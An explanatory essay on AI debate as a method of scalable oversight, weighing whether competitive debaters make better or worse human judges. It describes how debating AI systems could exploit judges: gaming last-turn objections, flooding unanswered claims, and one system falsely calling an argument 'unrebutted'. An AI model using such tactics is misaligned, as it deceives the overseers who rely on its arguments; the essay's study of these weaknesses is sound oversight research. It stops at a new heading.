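# Does skill at competitive debate make people better or worse judges of AI arguments?

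## How AI debate uses a human judge, and how debating contests are decided

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is right. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. In the original version, the judge is a person who knows less about the question than either system, so the result depends a good deal on who the judge is.

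Competitive debaters are natural candidates to judge AI debates because they have long practice at listening to both sides, and researchers have hired them for experiments of this kind. But tournaments reward the better-argued case even if it is false, so people who have spent years judging that way might be slow to notice when a good argument leads to a false conclusion. A bad decision at a tournament loses a team a few points, but in AI debate developers use the judge's verdicts to train the systems to win, so the systems learn to exploit weaknesses that many judges share.

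### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing". One agent's win is the other's loss, and each trains to win as often as it can by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did to learn Go. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate. Nearly all the judge's influence therefore comes during training, and there may be no judge at the end to catch earlier mistakes.

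"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening before that answer would have picked Alaska. The debate ends when an agent has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind, and the judge never hears about beaches or February temperatures. The debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both agents are strong, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree, since the loser would have taken a better path if there were one.

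Irving and colleagues also modelled the judge as an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. If one agent offers a single answer *x* and *H* checks it, they can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) holds", the class known as NP. If two agents alternate, the form becomes "there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ …", and with polynomially many turns they can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory. For example, an agent that claims to know how many primes there are below a million must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the opponent says which. After about twenty halvings, the dispute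 concerns one number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

That judge needs almost no skill at weighing arguments, but it never makes a mistake, and the agents play perfectly. With human judges and ordinary language, the proposal depends on what its designers called their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If that is true, they hoped, training would reach a Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone) where both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They said the claim is empirical and may hold in some settings but not in others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) soon questioned whether the claim holds outside easily checked facts, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

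In a modest first test of debate, Irving and colleagues trained an AI judge to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing them after each had committed to a digit. When the liar could change its claim during the game, accuracy fell to 74.4%. No human judged these games, so they bear on human judges only by analogy. OpenAI's companion post, *AI safety via debate* (2018), described a version with people in every role, in which two debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The honest side tended to win, but the games were informal, and nobody compared judges with and without debate experience.

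### What depends on the judge

Irving and colleagues listed belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes rather than by its logic, among their reasons to worry. If an agent opens with a falsehood the judge already accepts, its opponent may be unable to change the judge's mind. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) treated debate more generally as an amplifier of the judge's strengths and weaknesses. Strong judges can follow reasoning they could never have produced and reach better answers than they would alone, while weak judges get their own biases back in a more persuasive form. This implies a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it fails. The threshold was an intuition that nobody had measured, but the choice of judges could matter a great deal if it exists, because a small difference in ability near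 it could decide whether training pushes agents towards honesty or away from it.

Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. That model would learn any habits shared by a small pool of human judges and apply them to far more debates than those judges saw. If the judges all came from one debating circuit, those habits would include its conventions.

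Experimenters usually measure the benefit of debate by comparing it with consultancy, in which one adviser argues to the judge without an opponent. The adviser is randomly assigned the right or the wrong one of two possible answers. If the judge accepts the adviser's answer with probability *p* when it is right and *q* when it is wrong, the judge is correct with probability ½*p* + ½(1 − *q*). A judge who believes every adviser (*p* = *q* = 1) or none (*p* = *q* = 0) scores 50%, and can score higher only by accepting right answers more often than wrong ones. Debate adds an opponent with an incentive to expose bad advice, so the difference in accuracy between the two conditions measures what the opponent contributes. Running both conditions with debaters and non-debaters as judges would also show whether debate experience helps a person use the opponent's objections, or only helps in spotting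 a bad argument when nobody objects.

### How tournaments pick a winner

In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose what to argue for and may agree. Irving and colleagues thought this important because no agent then has to defend a falsehood. Tournament debaters usually have no such choice. According to *Judging Debate*, the National Speech & Debate Association's guide for judges in the United States, debaters in most of the formats it covers learn their side before the round and will probably argue both sides during a tournament. A win is therefore very weak evidence about the topic, though it is evidence about the debaters. Experiments on AI debate fall between the two, since researchers generally assign one side the wrong answer, as Irving and colleagues did with their digits.

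British Parliamentary debate, one of three formats that come up repeatedly in this field, is used at the world university championship. Four teams of two compete, two teams on each side. They learn the motion (the proposal or statement in dispute) and their positions fifteen minutes before the debate starts, and prepare without coaches or the internet. Each debater speaks for seven minutes, and a panel then ranks the teams from first to fourth. Each team competes against all the others, including the one on its own side, so a panel can properly place one team in favour of the motion first and the other last. The ranking is therefore little evidence of whether the motion is true.

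In policy debate, an American format, two teams of two debate a topic they have known about for months. They bring prepared evidence, often deliver it very fast, and follow detailed conventions about unanswered arguments. Lincoln-Douglas debate is one against one. In the US league NCFCA, it concerns competing values and takes about 45 minutes, compared with about 75 for policy debate, according to NCFCA's *Debate Judge Prep Information*. At American universities, "Lincoln-Douglas" refers to one-on-one policy debate, according to the National Forensic Association's *Competition* page.

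Judges at British Parliamentary tournaments follow the *Debating and Judging Manual* of the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC). Senior judges compiled it for the 2015 championship in Malaysia, WUDC overhauled it in 2021, and the current edition comes from the 2026 championship in Sofia. Under the 2015 text, a team wins by being persuasive about whatever its side has to prove. To keep personal taste out of the decision, judges must imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who reads the newspapers, has no prior view on the motion, and sees through fallacies. This voter sticks to the material the debaters present unless it is wildly implausible or contradicts common knowledge. The compilers admit that hardly anyone is like this.

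The ordinary voter has no specialist knowledge, so judges who have some must put it aside. They may use the fact that Syria is in the Middle East, but not details of Iraqi troop movements. If a speaker relies on a technical term without explaining it, judges should discount the point even if they understood it. The rule can require a judge to ignore a known error. WSDC's *Judge Training*, written for the 2023 world championship for school teams, gives the example of a team that claims Britain made a million electric cars in a year. If the opposition doesn't challenge the figure, a judge who works in the industry and knows the true number is 39,000 must not hold the error against the team. This is a sensible way to be fair to teenagers, but a judge in an AI debate who did the same would be ignoring knowledge that could help them find the right answer.

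Tournament judges must also credit any argument that no other team rebuts, unless it is wildly implausible or contradictory, and it keeps its full weight to the end. Judges may assess for themselves how well a point would have survived attack only as a last resort, chiefly where the order of speeches gave nobody the chance to attack it. In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, by contrast, an agent need only show that *one* of the opponent's arguments is flawed to win, because this lets a short debate stand in for a long one. They foresaw that if an agent makes one moving point and one feeble one, and the opponent shows that the feeble one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. Tournament rules would give the judge a further reason to credit the moving point, because nobody rebutted it.

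Under the 2015 text, judges give no separate credit for fine speaking, and they may not mark a speaker down for an accent they can understand or reward a speech for being clever or funny. Style counts only as far as it gets reasons across, which includes conveying how much they matter. The text therefore prefers a vivid sentence about life-threatening poverty to a bland one about deprivation in the lower deciles. No rule can settle whether judges can credit vividness for clarity without also being swayed by it. Formats also differ on style, which earns 40% of the marks in its own right in the schools championship.

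### Three skills under one name

Being "good at debate" may mean being good at building a case, at deciding who argued better, or at deciding what is true. Competitors practise building a case for whichever side they are given. Tournament judges practise deciding who argued better, and many of them used to compete. Neither competitors nor judges are scored on whether they found the truth.

An invented example shows how the last two skills can lead to opposite verdicts. Ruth and Omar disagree about whether a tap that gives 15 litres a minute will fill a 10,000-litre tank in ten hours. Ruth argues that it will, because water pressure rises at night and lifts the flow by a fifth, to 18 litres a minute, which gives 10,800 litres. Omar replies that 15 litres a minute for 600 minutes is only 9,000 litres, but he doesn't address her claim about pressure. A tournament judge who is asked who argued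 better has good grounds for choosing Ruth, because that claim is plausible, would settle the question if true, and went unanswered. Now suppose the judge is a plumber who is asked what is true. The plumber should choose Omar, knowing that this kind of tap contains a regulator that keeps the flow steady whatever the pressure.

A judge who knows nothing about plumbing is in a harder position. Ruth's case rests entirely on a figure she did not support and would have offered whether or not it was true. But the judge can still learn something from Omar's silence. If Omar were a very strong debater who knew about the regulator, he would have mentioned it, so his silence would suggest that Ruth was right. Irving and colleagues relied on this kind of inference in the cat-and-dog game, where a debater who could easily expose a lie and doesn't has in effect conceded the point. A judge who carries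 the tournament convention about unanswered claims over to AI debate is therefore not simply making a mistake. However, the convention is only as reliable as the silent debater is skilled, and a judge who applies it as a rule of the game has no reason to ask how skilled that debater is.

### What would count as a better judge

The simplest measure of judging skill is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match an answer known to the experimenters but hidden from the judge. Most tournament motions, such as whether to invade North Korea, have no known answer. Studies of tournaments can therefore show whether judges agree with one another or favour one side, but not whether they find the truth. Experiments with known answers can show whether debaters judge more accurately, provided that people with and without debate experience judge the same exchanges. If a group of debaters scores 75%, we can't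 tell whether their experience helped without comparing them with non-debaters on the same questions.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated judge reports 80% confidence, the verdict is right 80% of the time. Suppose two judges are each right 75% of the time, but one always reports 75% confidence and the other always reports 95%. They are equally accurate, but the second judge's errors will have more influence on a training process that gives more weight to confident verdicts. Good calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful. Someone who answers "50%" to every two-way question and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help anyone choose between the two options.

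The remaining measure is how well a judge resists irrelevant features of presentation, such as length, fluency, a confident tone or speaking order. An experimenter can test this by keeping the arguments fixed, changing one of these features, and counting how many verdicts change. Ordinary accuracy scores can hide a judge's susceptibility to these features, because the more fluent side in a given set of debates may happen to be right about as often as it is wrong, or more often. But if fluency wins verdicts, training will make an AI system more fluent on every question, including the ones where it is wrong.

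## The case that debate training makes better judges

A judge in an AI debate has to remember what each side claimed, notice which claims went unanswered, and wait to decide until both sides have finished. Competitive debaters do this at every tournament, while most other people rarely have to. The case for debaters as judges is that this practice should make them less likely to lose track of an argument or decide too soon.

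Judges do make such mistakes. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at New York University had people debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The judge chose the wrong answer in about two dozen debates, and the researchers tagged each of these with one or more causes. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition the judge had, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other.

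However, 15 of the 19 people who took turns debating and judging in that study had at least a year of competitive debate experience, so debaters probably made most of these errors. The tally combines everyone's errors, so we can't tell from it whether non-debaters would have made more. Researchers have tested most of the relevant skills separately, usually on people chosen without regard to debate experience, so the evidence for each is indirect.

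### Keeping track of who answered what

Debaters and tournament judges usually take notes in columns, one for each speech, so that every argument sits beside the reply to it and a gap shows where nobody replied. A judge with this habit should be less likely to miss a clear argument. But judges in the New York debates missed arguments even though they could reread the written debates, so better notes might not have helped.

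Experience may help more with interpreting what debaters leave unsaid, which is probably the best argument for using former competitors as judges. Silence from a skilled debater is more informative than silence from a weak one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who don't yet know how skilled the debaters are can decide only when one side has positively proved its case, and can rely more on silence as they learn. Someone who has competed knows what a strong debater would have said at a given point, and how often a good one runs out of time.

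But their experience is with how people debate. In the same study, GPT-4, a leading AI model of 2023, also debated. About 35% of the material it quoted from the stories repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. Judges rated how well it engaged with its opponent's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters. A judge who treated GPT-4's silence on an argument like a skilled person's would have read far too much into it. Later models are much more capable, but a judge would still have to learn how to interpret each one's silence.

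### Noticing evasion

A debater with no good answer can answer a slightly different question. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton report four studies showing that listeners can miss this when the two questions are similar. They attribute this to listeners usually working out whether they like the speaker instead of checking whether the answer fits the question. Listeners even preferred a speaker who answered a similar question fluently over one who answered the right question haltingly.

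Debaters have a practical reason to check whether an argument has been answered, since pointing out that the other side hasn't answered helps win rounds. Checking should keep them from giving credit for a reply that doesn't address the argument. In the New York study, a failure to respond to the other debater contributed to 21% of the wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues counted this as the honest debater's mistake, but judges could ask questions between rounds, so one who noticed the missing reply could have asked for it.

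Keeping the question on screen is a much easier way to help judges catch dodges than years of debating, and any interface for AI debate could do it. Rogers and Norton found that listeners caught more dodges when the question stayed visible during the answer. They didn't test debaters, so nobody knows whether debate experience would help further.

### Asking questions that force a commitment

In policy debate, each speaker faces three minutes of cross-examination after their first speech. A good questioner gets the opponent to commit to a definite claim that the questioner's side can then attack. A judge with this skill could draw out evidence that a debater would prefer not to discuss. The skill should matter most in consultancy, where there is no opponent to question the adviser. In 52% of the consultancies that the New York judges got wrong, they failed to extract the key evidence from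 a dishonest adviser. In some other consultancies, careful questioning did bring it out.

Research on lie detection suggests that questioning can make a large difference. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), an expert interviewed 33 people, some of whom had cheated, and judged every one correctly. Five other experts then conducted 89 interviews and were right about cheating 97.8% of the time. The experts specialized in detecting deception and had no stated background in debate.

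The researchers also showed recordings to students, who were right 79% of the time about the first expert's interviews and 94% of the time about a sample of the others. So most of the skill lay in asking the questions, and students without that skill could still make good use of the answers. If the opposing AI system asks good questions, an ordinary judge may need only to read the replies. If the judge does have to ask questions, the relevant experience is competing in debates, since tournament judges mostly listen.

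### Knowing the tactics from having used them

Competitive debaters learn to make a weak case look strong, so they might be quicker to notice when someone else does. This should protect them as judges from dishonest debaters who exploit a false intuition or win on style.

There is some evidence that people who are good at deceiving are also good at detecting deception. In *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013), 51 adults played a group game in which they took turns stating true or false opinions while the others judged whether they were lying. The better liars were also better at detecting lies, and this didn't seem to depend on intelligence. *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) repeated the game with 75 people and found a correlation of 0.47 between the two skills. But the group as a whole judged correctly only 51.5% of the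 time, no better than chance. The correlation also doesn't show that practice at lying improves detection, since some people may just be good at both.

An experiment can separate the effect of practice from talent by deciding who gets the practice. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) did this with a computer game about four manipulation tactics, including fake expertise and emotional storytelling. In three studies with 2,326 people, some players helped the manipulators, some fought them, and a control group played neither version. Everyone then rated social media posts. Playing the manipulator improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from others by 0.16 standard deviations, and playing the opponent improved it by 0.31. The difference between the two versions was not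 statistically significant in any single study, but the results don't suggest that people learn more from using a tactic than from opposing it. Debaters practice both using and opposing tactics, and they do so for years rather than minutes.

People who merely become suspicious of everything may also appear to get better at spotting manipulation. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a paper on an earlier game of this type, describes how this can happen, depending on which posts the researchers choose. In their third study, Appel and colleagues found that players judged manipulative posts more harshly but not honest ones, so the players seem to have become better at telling the two apart, as a judge needs to do.

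### Setting one's own opinion aside

Competitors argue for whichever side they draw, and tournament judges must decide as if they had no view on the motion. Practice at setting aside their own views should reduce belief bias. The New York study couldn't test this properly because its judges had little prior opinion to set aside. The stories were fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in either answer.

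In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) tested how well debaters keep their own beliefs separate from the side they have to argue. They surveyed 473 debaters at four British Parliamentary tournaments, which assigned sides at random, and offered prizes for accurate beliefs about facts relevant to the motions. For a motion on free movement in the European Union, for example, they asked how many British people thought the Schengen area did their country more harm than good. After fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion gave facts that supported it a probability 7 percentage points higher than debaters arguing against it did. After an hour of debate, the gap was still about 5 points. Raising the prize for accuracy tenfold made no clear difference.

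This counts against the idea that switching sides keeps debaters neutral. But the gap was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and 4 among more experienced ones, which is what we would expect if practice helps. We would also expect it if people who are easily carried away quit debating sooner. Experience made no difference to another bias, the tendency to overrate the chances of teams arguing the debater's own side in other rooms.

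Judges of an AI debate aren't assigned a side, but they may bring political opinions with them. The results on political opinions are more encouraging. Before the debates, the factual beliefs of people whose politics matched the motion leaned towards it by 4.6 points. Afterwards, the lean was only 1.4 points. Hearing the other side seems to have helped, but everyone in the sample was a debater, so we can't say whether non-debaters would have moved as far.

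Schwardmann and colleagues also put the factual questions to tournament judges, who had no side to defend. The judges' answers would have won the prize 69.3% of the time, compared with about 65.5% for the debaters, a small advantage for not having a side. But answering "50%" to every question would have won 75% of the time under the scoring rule, so the judges, though neutral, were overconfident about the facts.

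### Who acts on this view

Michael and colleagues hired 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk by Michael (2024), says this was half the team. The researchers wanted strong debaters to stand in for future AI systems that would argue better than GPT-4, and the same people also judged. The hiring is therefore weak evidence that the researchers thought debaters make better judges. For future work, they recommend "skilled (but non-domain-expert) human judges" who receive calibration training and continuous feedback, but they don't say that the skill has to come from debating. They exclude subject experts because a judge who already knows the answer doesn't need the debate.

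They do want judges to be able to set rules, such as requiring debaters to respond to every claim. Michael adds in the talk that a judge could accept arguments only from debaters who follow such rules, and that the opponent could help enforce them. This is close to how debate contests work. In 2026, a former policy debater proposed on an online forum that AI debate should adopt contest rules outright. The debater was responding to experiments in which one AI model proposed an answer and another criticised it. The critics had learned to save their best objection for the final turn, when nobody could reply.

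In policy debate, debaters may introduce new arguments only in the first four speeches, called constructives, and must use the four rebuttals to continue the arguments already made. Tournament judges ignore anything new in the last speech. The side in favour of the motion has the advantage of speaking last, but it has little time for its first rebuttal. In the high school version, it has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of opposing speeches. The post also recommended cross-examination to expose errors and bad citations, and suggested that limits on the amount of text could replace limits on speaking time.

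If developers adopted these rules, they would have a new reason to hire experienced policy debate judges, who constantly decide whether a late argument is new or only develops an old one. But a judge who enforces the rule well will sometimes choose the wrong answer, because the late objection may be correct. The hope is that AI systems trained under the rule would raise the objection earlier. The post offered no experiments to show that they would, and conceded that policy debaters game their own rules by speaking at about 300 words a minute. Other former debaters were sceptical in their replies.

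### What debating does for students

Education researchers have studied the effects of debate training for much longer. A 1999 meta-analysis pooled studies of critical thinking among students who took communication courses or competed in forensics, the American term for organised speech and debate contests. Across all these activities, the correlation with critical thinking was 0.18 in studies that followed students over time and 0.20 in studies that compared groups at one point in time. Forensics showed the largest benefit.

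The meta-analysis reported this as a 44% increase in critical thinking ability, which is misleading. The figure comes from converting a correlation of 0.18 into success rates of 59% in one group and 41% in the other. 59 is 44% more than 41, but that doesn't mean anyone's ability rose by 44%. The effect is a little over a third of a standard deviation. Some of that may be because stronger students are the ones who join debate. Following the same students over time removes part of this problem, but students also improve as they get older.

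The best evidence on policy debate comes from Boston's public schools. Schueler and Larned, in *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-going*, used records of 3,515 debaters over eleven school years, according to *Study* (2023), a press release from the American Educational Research Association. They compared students' results in years when they debated with years when they didn't, and also with the progress of similar students who never joined. This removes the effect of anything about a student that stays the same, such as family background. Debate raised English scores by 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The gains were mostly in analytical skills, and students who had been doing worst gained most.

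That is a large effect for a school programme. Litan, Willingham and Schueler (2023), in *How competitive debate can improve public education*, compare it with the 0.19 that an average ninth-grader gains in a year and the 0.05 that reading programmes typically achieve in randomised trials. (Willingham runs the Boston Debate League, and Schueler co-wrote the study.) The gain might still have come from students joining debate in a year when they were becoming keener on school anyway, but then they would probably have improved at maths too, and the study found no significant effect there. The study's finding that debaters were more likely to graduate and go to college is less secure, because a student graduates only once and has no other year for comparison.

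Newer experiments avoid selection effects by assigning debate training at random. MIT News reported on two, one with 471 employees of a large American company and one with 975 university participants. Eighteen months after a nine-week course, the trained employees were about 12 percentage points more likely than the others to have moved into leadership roles, which the researchers attributed to greater assertiveness. An assertive judge might press a debater harder or just decide sooner, but the experiments didn't measure either.

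If debaters judge better because able people take up debating, an AI developer can still benefit from hiring them, although it could also test applicants' reasoning directly. A developer that wants to train its existing judges will benefit only if debating itself improves judgment, including in people who didn't choose to debate. Schueler and Larned say the effect on such people remains to be studied.

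Reading well and picking the true side of a debate are different skills. A reading test puts the whole passage in front of the student, and nobody is trying to mislead them. The judges in New York saw on average 3.5% of the story, in extracts chosen by two people who each wanted to win. The Boston gains might carry over to that task, but they could be too small to matter much. For example, if judges' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the whole Boston effect carried over, accuracy would rise by 1.3 points. Years of university debating might do more, or might teach habits that reading tests don't detect. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to debate training or another course of the same length, then have both groups judge the same debates with known answers.

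## The case that debate training makes worse judges

Tournament judges practise deciding who debated better, and some of what they learn could lead them to the wrong answer in an AI debate. They learn to accept claims that nobody has answered, and to admire the kinds of argument that win on their circuit. Many were competitors first, and arguing for assigned sides may distort a person's beliefs. The evidence for these worries is indirect. It comes from judging guides, the testimony of former debaters and experiments on competitors, and none of it compares the accuracy of judges with and without debate experience.

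### Treating silence as agreement

In policy debate, a team that fails to answer an argument has "dropped" it. A dropped argument is "automatically considered true, even if you personally disagree with it", according to the *General Debate Judge Guide*, an undated handbook for judges at an American student tournament. Students don't choose their topic or side, so in fairness to them, the rule leaves pointing out errors to their opponents, not the judge.

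A team must answer an argument at the first opportunity and can't come back to it later. The team that made the argument has to repeat it in every later speech, or the judge disregards it. At the end, the judge weighs the surviving arguments by how much they matter. Dropping an argument therefore loses only that argument, but an important enough one decides the round. Hahn, Hahn and Hobeika (2013), in *Finding Your Voice*, a textbook for college policy debaters, give an example of a judge's entire written reason for a decision: "voted Affirmative on the dropped turn on politics". (The Affirmative is the side in favour of the motion, and a turn is an argument that an opponent's point really helps your own side.)

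*Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable* (Piotrowski, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. Piotrowski coaches Public Forum, another American school format with two teams of two. Suppose one team claims, without evidence, that huge data centres will use so much water that they destroy the environment and cause human extinction. It adds that extinction outweighs everything else. The other team never answers the argument but is ahead on every other point.

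Some invented numbers show how much the convention matters. Suppose the other team has proved that the data centres would save 10,000 lives through better medicine, and that extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive. A judge using common sense might put the chance of extinction by this route at one in a billion, which is an expected loss of 8 lives, so the data centres win easily. A judge who treats the claim as true compares 8 billion lives with 10,000. Partial scepticism doesn't help much, because the extinction claim wins unless the judge, with no help from the other team, puts its probability below one in 800,000. According to Piotrowski, many Public Forum judges would instead treat a claim like this as certain until the other side contradicted it.

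The convention of accepting unanswered arguments as true is riskier still when one side can make claims with little effort. Some human debaters read out long lists of minor objections, hoping their opponents will run out of time to answer one. *Debate and the Virtue of Intellectual Integrity*, an essay from a debate coaches' association, criticises tactics "designed only to muddy the water". If an AI system defending a wrong answer makes twelve false claims and its opponent has room to refute only ten, someone looking for the truth would distrust the remaining two, because the same system has just been wrong ten times. A judge who follows the convention would consider each argument separately and count both as true.

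### The judge as a blank slate

Hahn and colleagues describe two common approaches to judging college policy debate. Some judges imagine they are legislators voting on the proposed policy. Others aim to be a *tabula rasa*, or blank slate, with no preconceptions about how a debate should run, and apply whatever standards the debaters persuade them to use. In British Parliamentary debate, judges take the role of an ordinary intelligent voter, who at least has some common knowledge.

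A blank-slate judge lets debaters argue about what the debate is about. In one of the textbook's examples, a team proposes a policy against human trafficking, and its opponents object to the team's gendered pronouns. The team wins if the judge accepts that the debate is about policy, because its plan would protect millions of people from traffickers. If the opponents persuade the judge that the debaters' own language matters more, the judge decides the debate based on the pronouns. This may be educational for students, but in an AI debate it would let a system that can't defend its answer argue about something else, such as whether the judge should reward the side with more sources.

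Piotrowski argues that no judge is a blank slate. If we shorten the claim about data centres step by step to "Data centers → extinction!", every reasonable judge will at some point say that the team hasn't made an argument. (Judges aren't blank slates about politics either, according to *The "dirty slate"* (2005), a thesis on parliamentary debate.) Piotrowski also thinks that judges who try hard to stay neutral often complete the debaters' arguments for them. They read parts of the evidence that the debaters skipped, and use their own knowledge of the topic to connect sentence fragments. At the 2026 Tournament of Champions, a successful team's case that Russia would attack Europe included the words "Increased artillery 17-fold", with no explanation of why more artillery would make Russia attack.

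When an argument skips steps, a judge who has heard the full version many times may fill them in without noticing, while a newcomer would have to ask for them. Debate experience could therefore make a judge easier to mislead, at least when the missing steps are wrong.

### Giving judges different rules

An obvious reply is that these are only conventions, and a developer can tell its judges to follow others. Tournament judges already differ in what they accept. College policy debate judges publish statements of how they decide, which debaters read before a round and adapt to. Piotrowski counts an argument only if it contains a claim, a reason and a consequence that the judge could explain back to the debaters without adding any reasoning. If an argument becomes complete only in a late speech, Piotrowski treats it as new and ignores it.

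This rule would exclude the argument about data centres, since the team never explained how using water leads to extinction. But a complete argument can still be false, as in the earlier water tank example, where Ruth's argument about pressure rising at night has a claim, a reason and a consequence but is wrong. Judges in an AI debate therefore also need to be told to say which answer is true and to use whatever they know in deciding.

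It is unclear from the evidence whether experienced judges would find that instruction hard to follow after years of doing the opposite, or would switch as easily as they switch between formats. Avoiding former debaters wouldn't remove the problem, because AI researchers have started to borrow the convention. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran debates between AI models on policy motions, and their judging criteria included tracking dropped arguments. A person who had never seen a tournament would pick up the habit from instructions like these.

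### What competition rewards

In 2026, two former competitors who now work on AI debate responded to the proposal to run AI debates under the rules of policy debate. David Africa won the world's largest debating tournament, which uses a parliamentary format, and chaired its final as a judge the following year. Ethan Elasky was a highly ranked Lincoln-Douglas debater in high school. Both think human debate competitions teach us more about how AI debate could fail than about its promise.

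Africa compared training an AI system on judges' verdicts to the way fashions spread among debaters. Debaters speak very fast, or say "structural reasons" where the phrase doesn't apply, because judges reward these habits. Such a phrase may begin as a sign of a good argument, but once judges reward it, debaters can use it without the argument. Africa had run a few experiments on AI debate and thought something similar happened in them. A judge from the circuit where a fashion began may be the least likely to notice it, though no one has tested this.

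Elasky made a similar point about the American formats. Lincoln-Douglas and policy debate have faced the most competitive pressure, and Elasky thinks they have become games with almost no fixed rules beyond the two sides, the speech times and a motion announced in advance. Debaters often don't debate the motion. Elasky enjoyed policy debate and still thinks it is good for students, but an outsider would struggle to recognise it as a discussion of the topic.

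Elasky also warned that competitive debating gives people the wrong picture of AI debate. Human debaters must set out their whole case in their opening speeches. In the theoretical versions of AI debate, the systems follow one path through a tree of arguments that may be far too large to write out. If each side had to write out its full case, debate could settle only questions in a class called MA, where a judge with access to random numbers can check a single written proof. Complexity theorists believe this class is much smaller than PSPACE, the class in the 2018 proposal. Elasky accepted this only recently, and says it is a big change of view for many people who have debated. A judge who still expects complete cases might penalise an honest system for leaving most of its argument unstated, even though the method requires this.

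Competition affects which judges decide rounds as well as what debaters say. Hahn and colleagues explain that college policy teams rank the judges at a tournament and can "strike" a limited number, who then don't judge them. A team with an unusual style will strike the judges who dislike it. A developer that hires the judges debaters like most may therefore get people who are especially receptive to the style that currently wins.

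Contests don't always reward bad arguments. Piotrowski says Public Forum debaters now use better evidence and have better technique than those of 2016, and credits judges for voting to reward both. College policy judges can give a team the win while scoring its opponents higher as speakers, which suggests they can separate a good performance from a good case. But judges can reward only what they can recognise, and although they can see whether a debater has cited a source properly, they usually can't tell whether the conclusion is true.

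### An AI system built to win policy debates

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which is designed to produce exactly what policy judges reward. Its teams of AI agents write all the speeches in a policy debate, drawing on more than three million pieces of evidence that debaters have used at school and college tournaments. DeepDebater won 17 of 20 simulated rounds against cases that people had written, winning nine of the ten in which it opposed the motion and eight of the ten in which it supported it.

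However, an AI judge decided these rounds from the transcripts. The researchers also gave the transcripts to two other AI judges, and reported win rates of 80% and 83%. The 83% figure needs an explanation, because no whole number of wins out of 20 produces it. The three AI judges largely agreed, but nobody measured whether the winning side was right. If the verdicts depended on how well the system argued, we would expect it to have similar success on both sides, as it did.

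Five debate coaches, each with more than ten years' experience, rated three arguments by the AI system and three by people, without knowing which were which. They gave the system 4.45 out of 5 for factual accuracy and the people 3.98. Nobody checked the claims against known answers, so the system's arguments may have been more accurate or may only have looked that way to the coaches. Roush and colleagues did not ask non-debaters to rate the same arguments.

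In a sample round about creating a North American Union, the system closely copies the habits of human debaters. The side in favour says its plan is vital to prevent "extinction-level environmental harms". In its last speech, the side against calls one of its own arguments "unrebutted", although the other side has just rebutted it at some length. A judge who treats silence as agreement gives debaters a reason to claim that their opponents were silent. Tournament conventions create this problem, but the skills that tournaments teach would protect against it here, because an experienced judge with good notes would catch this particular lie.

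DeepDebater also suggests that AI debate may leave fewer falsehoods unanswered than human debate does. People leave arguments unanswered partly because they run out of time. DeepDebater reads the entire transcript before each speech, and the AI judge often praised it for answering its opponent line by line. If AI opponents catch nearly every false claim, how a judge treats the unanswered ones matters less. There is also some evidence that debate helps human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. On related subtopics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant. These figures combine all the judges, so they don't show whether debate experience helped or hurt.

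But more speed and space also let a dishonest system make more claims. In the 2018 proposal, each system trains against copies of itself, so if one debater has a false belief, its opponent probably shares it and won't object. A judge who takes a strong opponent's silence as a sign of truth would then accept the errors that both systems share.

### Coming to believe one's own side

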